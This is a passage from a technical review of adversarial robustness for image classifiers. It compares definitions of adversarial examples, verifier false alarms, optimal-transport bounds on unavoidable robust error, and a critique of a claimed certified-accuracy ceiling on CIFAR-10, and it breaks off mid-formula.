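According to Diochnos and colleagues, Szegedy and co-authors used the prediction-change definition. Robust accuracy is based on the constant-in-the-ball definition, which is still the standard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) both use it. Tramèr and colleagues describe the exact-in-the-ball definition, with no limit on distance, as the broadest definition of an adversarial example. They say it proved difficult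 to work with because it depends on an oracle, so researchers turned to small changes around labelled images.

If ε is smaller than the label-change distance ε*(x), every image in the region that people can assign to a class has the same label as x. The constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions therefore agree on all of these images, and the prediction-change definition agrees with them if the classifier labels x correctly.

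If ε is at least ε*(x), the region contains an image that must get the old label under "constant in the ball" but a new label under "exact in the ball", so no classifier can satisfy both throughout the region.

### The possible cases

In the table, the original image shows a 3.

| Answer at the centre | Changed image shows | Answer on the changed image | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
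|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | no error | no error | no error |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | error | error | error |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | error | error | no error |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | no error | no error | error |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | error | error | error |
| 3 | no digit | 5 | error | error | undefined |
| 3 | no digit | 3 | no error | no error | undefined |
| 3 or 5 acceptable: 3 | 3 or 5 | 5 | error | error | no error |
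| 8 | 3 | 3 | error | no error | no error |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | no error | error | error |

If a perturbation has changed a 3 into a 5, only the exact-in-the-ball definition counts the label 5 as correct and the label 3 as a mistake. An image that has become a 5 but is still classified as a 3 is called an invariance example.

If the image no longer shows a digit, there is no correct label to compare the classifier's answer with, as exact in the ball requires. Taken literally, the definition would make every answer wrong, because a digit classifier can't answer "garbage". Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the classifier to agree with people only on inputs that people can label. Constant in the ball can still be applied to these images, but if the original image showed a 3, it counts 3 as the right answer even when people can no longer see one.

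An image that could be a 3 or a 5 has two acceptable labels. The formula h(x′) ≠ c(x′) allows only one, so the table uses a version that accepts either label.

The last two rows show why prediction change can mislead when the classifier is wrong about the original. This test flags the changed image that the classifier gets right and passes the one it gets wrong. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) ask whether the original should then count as the adversarial example of its correctly classified neighbour. They avoid this question by counting adversarial examples only around originals that the classifier gets right.

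Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a stricter definition, under which a changed image is an adversarial example only if the classifier is right about the original, the true label stays the same, and the classifier is wrong about the changed image. Only the second row of the table qualifies. Under this definition they prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict, because a classifier that always gives the most likely label is never penalised for following a real change of class. They prove the same for the usual definition only under the assumption that the most likely label never changes within ε of an input. The drawback of the stricter definition is that it excludes invariance examples, so a classifier can miss real changes of class without counting as less robust.

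### Which classifiers the definitions favour

Diochnos and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier has no errors at any radius under the exact-in-the-ball definition, but can have many under the other two definitions. Gourdeau gives examples in which a classifier that ignores its input does better than a perfect one.

In one example, an input is a string of random bits, and its true label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1. An attacker may flip one bit. One flip can change the true label if all three bits are 1 (one input in eight) or if exactly one is 0 (three in eight). The table gives the share of inputs around which an attacker can find an error.

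| Classifier | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers 0 | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |

The useless classifier therefore does better under constant in the ball, although its ordinary error is 12.5% and the other classifier's is zero. Gourdeau notes that when the radius is large enough to cover every possible input, the best classifier under constant in the ball is one that gives every input the same label. The best classifier under exact in the ball is the one that labels every input correctly.

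The definitions can also give different measures of how much change a classifier withstands. Diochnos and colleagues study rules of the same kind, in which the label is 1 only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits, while a classifier has learned to check those 4 and 96 others. By their formulas, an attacker needs to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer (prediction change), but at most 5 on average to make it wrong (exact in the ball). The classifier therefore looks at least ten times as robust under prediction change. So few flips are enough to make it wrong because the attacker only has to set the 4 relevant bits to 1. The true label is then 1, but the classifier almost always still answers 0 because some of the other 96 bits are 0.

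Gourdeau concludes that the choice should depend on the problem. The constant-in-the-ball definition suits data whose classes are far apart. She says this is generally true of CIFAR-10 but not of MNIST, where a 3 can easily become an 8. The human study of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 found exceptions to this separation.

### What each definition requires

The prediction-change definition requires no labels, so an engineer can apply it to new images while a system is in use. The constant-in-the-ball definition requires one label for each original image, which every test set already has. The exact-in-the-ball definition requires the true label of every changed image tested. Certifying that a classifier is exact in the ball would require a mathematical description of how people label every image in the region.

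More data doesn't necessarily supply the missing labels. In another of Gourdeau's examples, the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are equal in every input that occurs naturally, so a learner can't tell which rule is right however much natural data it has. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree. If each rule is equally likely to be the true one, any learner will fail on at least half of the inputs on average.

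Gourdeau proves that, without assumptions about the data distribution, only trivial sets of rules can be robustly learned under the exact-in-the-ball definition, even if the attacker can flip just one bit. Other researchers have proved much more favourable results for the constant-in-the-ball definition, provided that some classifier can satisfy it on the data.

Testers often compromise by searching for images that change the classifier's answer and then asking people whether the class is still the same. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people judge whether each generated image still shows its original class, and they may answer "unsure". Only images that keep their label count as evidence of a genuine failure. This check excludes images whose class really changed, but the method can't find invariance examples, in which the class changes and the classifier's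 answer doesn't, because the search returns only images that changed the answer.

### False alarms from a verifier

A verifier, the program that produces certificates, can also return a counterexample, which is an image in the region that the network classifies differently from the original. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the changed answer is reasonable.

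An imagined expert, O, gives each image a set of acceptable labels instead of a single one. A counterexample x′ is genuine if the network's label for it, h(x′), is not in O(x′), and a false alarm if it is. This extends the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness, which compares h(x′) with the correct label of x′, to allow more than one correct label. In one example, the verifier reports that a network changed its answer from 0 to 6, but the changed digit does look like a 6, so the counterexample is a false alarm.

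In these false alarms, the verifier correctly reports that the network's answer changed. But verifiers can also be wrong about the network itself. Loose approximations can make them fail on robust inputs, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls these failures false negatives. Verifiers can also have software faults. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test problems with known answers and found numerical tolerance problems and a programming bug in popular verifiers.

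Afzal and colleagues used other networks in place of a human expert, because asking a person about thousands of counterexamples was impractical. For MNIST, they used 9 networks and accepted any label that at least 3 of them predicted. For CIFAR-10, they used 13 networks and required 4 votes. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the requirement.

They ran a leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, on three networks and 1,000 randomly chosen images for each dataset. Their headline false-alarm rates, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, match the results for only the first network listed for each dataset, at a radius of 0.03. Across all the networks and radii, the rates range from 2.8% to 8.8% for MNIST and from 1.95% to 4.9% for CIFAR-10.

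Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for those first two networks by hand.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False alarms according to the other networks | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (1.95%) |
| False alarms according to the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |
| False alarms according to both | 35 | 8 |

The paper reports a manual rate of 12.86% for MNIST, but its counts, 79 out of 695, work out to 11.4%. It also reports that 88.63% of the counterexamples were genuine, which fits 79 false alarms. The two published percentages can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%.

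Most counterexamples were genuine even by the manual check. The share probably depends on the radius and the search method. It can be much lower when no norm limits the change, as *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found. The study compared five programs that generate images that a classifier does not label as expected. For house numbers, all the images were meant to show a 5. Two people looked at each image, and the study kept those that both recognised as a digit and agreed about. Of these, the share that still showed a 5 ranged from 79% for the best program to 9% for two of the others.

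### Allowing several labels during the search

Afzal and colleagues also collected the labels that the other networks gave the original image, and set the verifier to report only answers outside that set. For example, if those labels were 1 and 7, the verifier could report an answer of 8 but not 7.

They tried this on the first MNIST network at a radius of 0.03 and checked the results by hand. The verifier found 682 counterexamples, of which 22 (3.2%) were false alarms. The number of images for which the verifier proved the network robust rose only slightly, from 294 to 307.

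The number of genuine counterexamples rose from 616 to 660, so in roughly 44 cases the verifier had first reported a reasonable change of answer even though the same region also contained a real mistake. A false alarm therefore doesn't show that the network is robust on that region, because the verifier may have stopped before finding a real mistake.

The modified search applies the original image's set of labels to the whole ball, so it can misjudge the network's answers on changed images. If the set is {1, 7}, an answer of 7 counts as correct even when the changed image is plainly a 1, and an answer of 4 counts as an error even when the image has clearly become a 4. Using a set reduces the problem for ambiguous originals, but the radius must still be small enough that the set remains right throughout the ball.

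In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) had earlier allowed sets of labels, which they chose for whole classes instead of individual images. One of their datasets, EuroSAT, consists of small satellite images. Each has one label, although an image labelled "highway" may also show a river or a field. Leino and Fredrikson name groups of classes that a network may confuse. The network passes only if the set of its few highest-scoring classes stays the same throughout the region and fits within one of these groups.

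Leino and Fredrikson's EuroSAT network had a certified accuracy of 74.9% with an ordinary guarantee. Allowing confusion with highways and rivers raised it to 79.8%, and also allowing confusion between two kinds of cropland raised it to 81.9%. They acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the test being easier. The groups of classes that may be confused apply to every image, so the network may confuse a river with a highway even where a person could easily tell them apart.

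### Networks as judges

The manual check shows a weakness in using networks to judge another network's errors. The other networks missed far more false alarms than they wrongly reported. On MNIST, they missed 44 of the 79 false alarms and wrongly reported 13 others. On CIFAR-10, they missed 27 of the 35 and wrongly reported 4 others.

Their training may explain this. Six of the nine MNIST networks and nine of the thirteen CIFAR-10 networks had been trained for robustness, and such training made networks worse at recognising changed labels in tests by Tramèr and colleagues.

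Networks and people also tend to make mistakes on different images. *LAION-C* (2025) measures this with a score that is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures coincide only as often as they would by chance. Scores between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Using more networks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network to diagnose skin conditions from close-up photographs. All five failed on the same images far more often than chance would explain. If another network made the same mistake, a vote among these five would accept its answer as correct.

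Human experts had trouble with those images too. Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They measured agreement between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the recorded label on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.61 for the easier images but only 0.08 for the difficult ones, partly because some photographs were blurred. For such images, an expert's opinion may not settle whether a classifier made a mistake.

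*VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that answer questions about pictures, still uses a model as the judge but gives it an easier task. The judge is given the original input with its correct answer and decides whether the changed input has the same answer, has a different one or no longer makes sense. It may also abstain. It decides before seeing the tested model's answer, so that answer can't influence its decision.

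## Calculating the error that class overlap forces on every classifier

When two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, their robustness regions overlap and no classifier can be right throughout both. A few such pairs barely matter in a dataset of 60,000 images, but thousands would make high robust accuracy impossible. The minimum robust error is the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on the data at a given radius ε, regardless of its size or training. As in the usual constant-in-the-ball definition, an answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the central image's label.

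### Six points on a line

Suppose class A has examples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has examples at 2.3, 3 and 4. An A and a B are linked if they are at most 2ε apart. For every link, a classifier must make a mistake somewhere in the region around at least one of the two examples. If removing some examples leaves no links, the regions around the remaining As do not meet those around the remaining Bs. A classifier can then be correct throughout all the remaining regions by answering A in those around the As and B everywhere else. The minimum robust error is therefore the smallest number of examples that includes at least one end of every link, divided by the total number of examples.

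At ε = 0.2, only the points 2 and 2.3 are close enough to link. No classifier can be robustly correct on both, so the minimum robust error is one in six. A classifier that switches from A to B at 2.25 achieves this.

At ε = 0.7, there are three links: 2 to 2.3, 2 to 3, and 1 to 2.3. Giving up 2 and 2.3 removes all three. Giving up one point is not enough, because the links 2 to 3 and 1 to 2.3 share no point. The minimum robust error is therefore two in six, and switching at 2.25 still achieves it.

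A set of links that share no points gives a lower limit on how many points must be given up, because each link requires giving up a different one. With two classes, the largest such set, called a maximum matching, gives the exact number. To see why, we start from every A that the matching leaves out. From an A, we follow any link to a B, and from a B, we go back only along its link in the matching. We mark every point along the way, including the starting As, then give up the marked Bs and the unmarked As.

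This choice touches every link: if the A end is marked, the B end is marked too and has been given up, and if the A end is unmarked, it has been given up itself. The choice also uses exactly one point from each link in the matching:

- A marked B must belong to the matching. Otherwise, the route to it would start and end at unmatched points, and swapping the links along the route that are in the matching for those that are not would produce a larger matching.
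- An unmarked A must belong to the matching, because the search started from all the others.
- No link in the matching loses both ends, because marking its B also marks its A.

At ε = 1.1, the minimum robust error is still two in six, but reaching it now lowers ordinary accuracy. The only pair of points that touches every link is 1 and 2, so the classifier must predict B throughout the region around 2.3. That region runs from 1.2 to 3.4 and includes the A at 2, which is therefore mislabeled. A classifier that labels all six examples correctly has a robust error of at least three in six at this radius.

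### Moving one class onto the other

A distribution can contain infinitely many inputs, so counting links no longer works. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) replaces the matching with a calculation from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

We can picture each class as a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, highest where inputs are most common. A transport plan specifies how much sand to move from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. If every move has a cost, the optimal transport cost is the lowest total cost of any plan.

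To study robustness, Bhagoji and colleagues make a move free if it covers at most 2ε and charge 1 per unit of weight for anything longer. The cost D is then the share of one class that no plan can pair with the other class within 2ε. For two equally common classes, they prove that

minimum robust error = (1 − D)/2.

In the six-point example, each point has a third of its class's weight. At ε = 0.7, two of the three As can move to different Bs without adding to D, so D is 1/3 and the formula gives 1/3, or two in six as before.

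*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof. Take any set S of inputs from class B. If S holds 30% of class B and the region within 2ε of S holds 10% of class A, then at least 20% of class B must be paired with As more than 2ε away. Strassen's theorem shows that the largest such difference between the two shares, over all possible sets S, equals D.

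The set S with the largest excess also gives the best classifier, which labels every image within ε of S as B and every other image as A. It is right throughout the region around every B in S, so it can fail only on Bs outside S and on As within 2ε of S. Its robust error is therefore (1 − D)/2, which matches the lower limit.

At ε = 0, inputs from the two classes match only if they are identical, and the formula gives the Bayes error. At the other extreme, the minimum robust error reaches 50%, the same as always giving one answer, when a transport plan can move one whole class onto the other without moving any input further than 2ε.

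### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5. For any radius below 1, the best classifier switches at 0. An attacker can push an input from the right-hand class across 0 if it starts below ε, and the left-hand class is a mirror image, so

minimum robust error = Φ(−(1 − ε)/0.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with centre 0 and spread 1 that lies below z.

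| Radius ε | Minimum robust error | Part added by the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 50% | 47.7 points |

To show that no classifier can do better, Pydi and Jog slide the left-hand curve to the right by 2ε. Where it then overlaps the right-hand curve, points from one class can be paired with points from the other that are 2ε away. Half of the overlapping area is error that no classifier can avoid, and it exactly equals the error in the formula. At ε = 1, the curves coincide.

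Bell curves never reach zero, so these classes overlap everywhere and every radius forces some error. Whoever chooses the radius has to decide how much forced error to accept. A limit of 5% allows a radius of up to about 0.18, and a limit of 10% allows up to about 0.36.

Much of the forced error comes from the scoring rule. Moving an input from 0.2 to −0.1 puts it where the left-hand class is more likely, so a sensible judge would change the label, but the rule still counts the old label as correct. At ε = 0.5, this accounts for 13.6 of the 15.9 percentage points of forced error.

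Robustness and accuracy do not always conflict, even when some error is unavoidable. In this example, switching at 0 gives both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error at every radius below 1. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2022) that one classifier also minimizes both errors for two equally common bell-curve classes under ℓ2, but that the two goals conflict when one class is more common.

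If nine in ten inputs come from the left-hand curve, for example, the most accurate classifier switches classes at 0.27. Its ordinary error is 1.2%, and its robust error at ε = 0.5 is 8.7%. The most robust classifier at that radius switches at 0.55, which lowers the robust error to 7.0% but raises the ordinary error to 1.9%.

### Bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Both groups applied the calculation to pairs of classes from image datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each class, measured the distance between every pair, and used a standard program to find the optimal matching. Pydi and Jog used 5,000 images per class.

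| Dataset and classes | Norm | Minimum robust error | Common radius | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | Almost always zero below 0.5, then 50% at 0.5 | 0.3 | Bhagoji and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ℓ∞ | Leaves zero after 0.2 (51/255) | 8/255 | Bhagoji and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ∞ | Still zero at 40/255 | 8/255 | Pydi and Jog |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ2 | Still zero at 3 | 0.5 | Pydi and Jog |

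The error jumps to 50% at a radius of 0.5 because a uniformly mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so all the regions overlap there.

The minimum robust error rises above zero when the first link appears, at a radius of half the smallest distance between classes in the sample. An error of zero therefore adds nothing to the separation measurements of Yang and colleagues. The calculation becomes useful at larger radii, where it shows whether a few unusual pairs overlap or most of the dataset does. There may also be a few links where the published error is zero, since one link among 10,000 images adds only 0.01 percentage points.

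A minimum robust error of zero on a sample doesn't imply a minimum of zero on the distribution it was drawn from. On average, a random sample's minimum is no higher than the distribution's, because a classifier chosen to suit the sample does at least as well on it as the classifier that is best overall. A zero also doesn't show whether people's labels stay the same within the region, and for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 they change.

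Pydi and Jog warn that the minimum error for the true distributions may be above zero at large radii. To imitate a fuller distribution, they replaced each image with a Gaussian distribution centered on it. This raised the minimum error for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3 from zero to 25%.

That figure has little bearing on photographs because the noise was enormous, with a spread equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes. For two images at that distance, the bell-curve formula gives a 25% error at radius 3 only if the noise added to each pixel value has a spread of about 9, which is nine times the full brightness range.

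### More than two classes

With three or more classes, several regions can share an input, and a matching no longer gives the exact answer. Suppose three equally common examples, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1 in ℓ2 distance. At ε = 0.55, each pair of regions overlaps, but no input lies in all three. At ε = 0.6, the centre of the triangle lies in all three.

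At either radius, a classifier with one fixed answer for each input can be right throughout only one of the regions, so its robust error is at least 2/3. Answering at random can lower this minimum to 1/2 at a radius of 0.55. Wherever two regions overlap, the classifier chooses between their two classes with equal probability, so every example has at least a 50% chance of a correct answer at every point in its region. At a radius of 0.6, all three regions contain the centre, where the chances of the three answers must add up to 1, so the minimum returns to 2/3. Random answers never lower the minimum when there are only two classes.

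(Under ℓ∞, three regions cannot overlap in pairs without all sharing an input, because the regions are boxes with parallel sides.)

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* gives a general method and includes a three-example case like this one. (The paper prints the accuracies for that case, 1/2 and 1/3, as if they were errors.) Let p be an example's share of the data and q the lowest chance of a correct answer anywhere in its region. The method maximises the sum of p × q over all examples, with the constraint that if examples of different classes have regions that share an input, their values of q can add up to at most 1. The minimum robust error is 1 minus this maximum. This is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve efficiently.

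Any group of up to ten examples from different classes might share an input, so there are too many possible constraints to include them all. The researchers therefore kept only the constraints on small groups, which can make the calculated minimum error too low but never too high. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, they found 3 million overlapping groups of three and 10 million of four, but adding these to the pairs did not change the result. In tests with three classes, groups of three began to affect the result only once the minimum robust error passed 40%. Pairs appear to be enough at the radii researchers normally use.

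For all ten classes, the study gives a minimum error of zero on MNIST at ℓ2 radii of 1.52 and 2, and on CIFAR-10 at radii of 1 and 2. Three of these four zeros must be rounded, because their radii exceed the half-distances that Park and colleagues measured, which were 1.20 for MNIST and 1.42 for CIFAR-10. The best certified networks had errors of 27% and 44% at the two MNIST radii, and 60% and 80% at the two CIFAR-10 radii. Overlap between the collected images therefore explains almost none of those errors.

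When there are three classes, ignoring one of them can also lower the robust error. Dobriban and colleagues describe three classes whose inputs form bell curves in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. A classifier that never predicts the middle class gets every input from that class wrong, but it can have a lower robust error than the most accurate classifier.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

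Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that training networks to resist attacks could improve ordinary accuracy when data were scarce but lowered it on full datasets. They argued that this loss may be unavoidable, and constructed a distribution for which it is unavoidable.

Each input has one strong value, either +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak values, which follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at η for class +1 and at −η for class −1. If there are 10,000 weak values and η is 0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

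An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift all the weak values to look like those of the other class. An attacked input from class −1 with a strong value of −1 then looks just like an unattacked input from class +1 whose strong value is wrong. A highly accurate classifier must label most of these unattacked inputs +1, so it also gives that label to the attacked ones.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on these data. With 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong value has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and no classifier has a higher robust accuracy. The theorem covers every classifier, so more data or a larger network would not raise these limits.

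Yang and colleagues answered that the classes in benchmark datasets are separated, which allows a classifier to be both robust and accurate. They cited the zeros from the transport calculations as further evidence. The classes that Tsipras and colleagues constructed do overlap, because their weak values follow bell curves.

A sample from that distribution would still pass the separation test. Two inputs from different classes almost always differ greatly in at least one of the 10,000 weak values. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest such pair would be about 4 apart in ℓ∞, while a link at ε = 0.06 requires a distance of at most 0.12. The sample's minimum robust error would therefore be zero, although the distribution's is 5%. An attacker can make a typical input look like one of the 5% of inputs in the other class whose strong value is wrong, but a dataset is extremely unlikely to contain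 such an input close enough to form a link.

This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on the test sets because close pairs are too rare to appear in them. Close pairs never appear in a sample of the constructed data, but any classifier trained without access to the test inputs would still have an expected robust error of at least 5% on those inputs.

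Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict whatever the classifier, but not that photographs have the structure that causes this conflict. Xiong and colleagues observe that most formal results in this field rely on simple artificial distributions with assumptions that are unrealistic for real datasets. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier may exist for a particular benchmark, and that networks may lose accuracy because they rely on fragile features. Yang and colleagues showed that the collected images do not force a conflict at the usual radii, but their measurements can't rule one out for new photographs.

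Settling the matter for photographs would require knowing their distribution. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a classifier with low robust error under ℓ2 can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its inputs in a small part of the input space. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small part, so they add a condition on overlap. Suppose that, for each class, some set contains all but a share δ of the class's inputs, and at most a share γ of the class's inputs lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. Pal and colleagues suggest, based on the robustness of human vision, that natural images are concentrated enough, but this evidence is indirect.

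Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, limit how far apart the most robust and most accurate classifiers' boundaries between two classes can be. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The unequal bell curves fit the second case. Their most robust switching point is about 0.27/(1 − ε), so at small radii it moves almost in proportion to ε.

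Morris and colleagues contrast their theorem with that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, although it applies to all classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because Morris and colleagues' theorem requires the likelihood of each class to vary continuously across the input space, while the strong value in the data Tsipras and colleagues constructed can only be +1 or −1.

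The new theorem also gives little practical guidance for images. In the smooth case, its constant typically grows in proportion to d, the number of values in an input, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The version for finite datasets needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that number has almost 7,000 digits.

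## Testing the claim that Bayes error caps certified accuracy

On collected CIFAR-10 images, overlap between classes forced no error at the usual radii. Zhang and Sun, by contrast, calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. They call this limit a "hard ceiling" on their project page, and report that the best published figure rose from 53.89% in 2017 to only 62.84% in 2023.

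Uncertain labels limit robust accuracy, but Zhang and Sun's formula overstates the error they make unavoidable. When the distribution is known exactly, the formula generally gives an accuracy that some classifier can reach, so it is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy rather than an upper bound.

### From blurred classes to a ceiling

A robust classifier must give the central label to a whole region. Zhang and Sun represent this by spreading each input's label evenly over its region, which blurs the classes into each other. They prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error. They then calculate the ceiling in four steps:

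1. Blur each class by averaging its density (the amount of data per unit of space) over the region around every point. The total blurred density is q.
2. At each point, find the class with the highest blurred density and treat it as the only class there.
3. Mark every point whose region contains more than one of these winning classes. These points lie within ε of a boundary between classes.
4. Count all the blurred data at marked points as errors. Elsewhere, count only the data that doesn't belong to the winning class.

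If K is the set of marked points and q(k|x) is class k's share of the blurred data at x, the unavoidable error is

ζ = ∫ over K of q(x) dx + ∫ outside K of (1 − maxₖ q(k|x)) q(x) dx,

and the ceiling is 1 − ζ. Zhang and Sun state this formula without a proof.

One test uses Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents whose distribution is known exactly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, blurring raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The formula gives an unavoidable error of 14.28%, which caps certified accuracy at 85.72%.

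On Moons, a small network with ordinary training had 91.23% ordinary accuracy and about 80% certified accuracy. With certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, ordinary accuracy was 89.66% and certified accuracy was 84.24%, within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's ceiling. None of the networks tested on the four datasets exceeded its ceiling. This only weakly supports the formula, because the same would be true of any sufficiently high ceiling.

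### Checking the formula on simple distributions

The calculations in this part are not from Zhang and Sun's paper. Suppose two classes are equally common, one spread evenly from −1.1 to −0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 1.1, and the radius is 0.1. A classifier that switches classes at 0 is right everywhere within 0.1 of every input, except possibly for the inputs −0.1 and 0.1, which have zero probability. The minimum robust error is therefore zero.

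Zhang and Sun's formula gives a different answer. Each class has a density of 0.5 before blurring. Blurring turns the sharp edge of the right-hand class at 0.1 into a slope that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.2, so its density there is 2.5x. The left-hand class is a mirror image. The blurred classes meet at 0 without overlapping, which makes the second term of the formula zero. The marked points run from −0.1 to 0.1, and the first term is

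2 × ∫₀^0.1 2.5x dx = 2 × 0.0125 = 0.025.

The formula therefore gives an unavoidable error of 2.5%, which comes entirely from a stretch that contains no real inputs. Weighting the points by the original distribution instead of the blurred one would give the correct value of zero.

The error also appears when the classes overlap. The table again uses the two bell curves centred at −1 and 1 with a spread of 0.5, for which the exact minimum robust error is known.

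| Radius | Bayes error after blurring | Exact minimum robust error | Zhang and Sun's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 15.9% | 19.5% |

At a radius of 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 80.5%, but a classifier that switches classes at 0 has a robust accuracy of 84.1%.

### Why the formula gives a floor

The formula effectively counts the perturbation twice. Blurring moves each input by a random amount within the radius, and step 3 then lets an attacker move it again by up to ε. The formula gives the robust error on blurred inputs for one particular classifier, the one that is best for the blurred data when there is no attack.

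That error can't be lower than the minimum robust error on the original data. If every input shifts by the same amount, shifting the classifier's boundaries to match leaves its robust error unchanged, so the shifted data have the same minimum robust error as the original data. The blurred data are a mixture of such shifted copies, and one classifier has to handle them all. Its robust error on each copy is at least that minimum, so its average over the copies is too.

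If the blurred data have no gaps, as in Moons, some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − ζ. The 85.72% for Moons is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable robust accuracy.

The Bayes error after blurring does give a valid ceiling on robust accuracy. If a classifier is right throughout the region around an input, it is also right at a random point in that region. So any classifier's robust error is at least its error on the blurred data, which is at least the blurred Bayes error. For Moons, this ceiling is 100% − 9.24% = 90.76%, so the best achievable robust accuracy lies between 85.72% and 90.76%.

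Zhang and Sun's argument goes wrong when they equate training for robustness with fitting the blurred data. Fitting the blurred data rewards a classifier for being right on average across each region, while robustness requires it to be right at every point.

### Estimating densities for images

CIFAR-10 poses a further problem because nobody knows the distribution of its images. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each collected image and adds the bumps together. The width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap in the estimate, but the paper gives neither their width nor their shape.

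Without the bumps, the collected images don't make any error unavoidable at this radius, because regions of different classes don't overlap. Zhang and Sun also prove in an appendix that the Bayes error is zero unless the same input occurs with two different labels. Any unavoidable error must therefore come from the estimated density, as in Pydi and Jog's test with very wide bell curves.

A rough calculation shows how wide the bumps might have to be to overlap much. The two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance. If each became a bell-shaped bump with a spread of 0.5 in every pixel value, the best classifier would confuse the two only 0.2% of the time, rising to 8% with a spread of 1, the full brightness range. Small overlaps among thousands of images can add up, but most pairs are much further apart than this one.

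It is also unclear how Zhang and Sun did the blurring for images. The method they name uses a fast Fourier transform, which normally needs density values on a grid. Such a grid is easy to build for the two-dimensional Moons data. For CIFAR-10, a grid with only two points for each of the 3,072 pixel values would need 2^3,072 points, a number with 925 digits.

### Certified accuracy at 2/255

Five years before Zhang and Sun's paper, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reported 68.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 86.2% ordinary accuracy. Their certified accuracy exceeds the 67.49% ceiling, which is direct evidence against the ceiling.

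They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and the noise has a spread of σ, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

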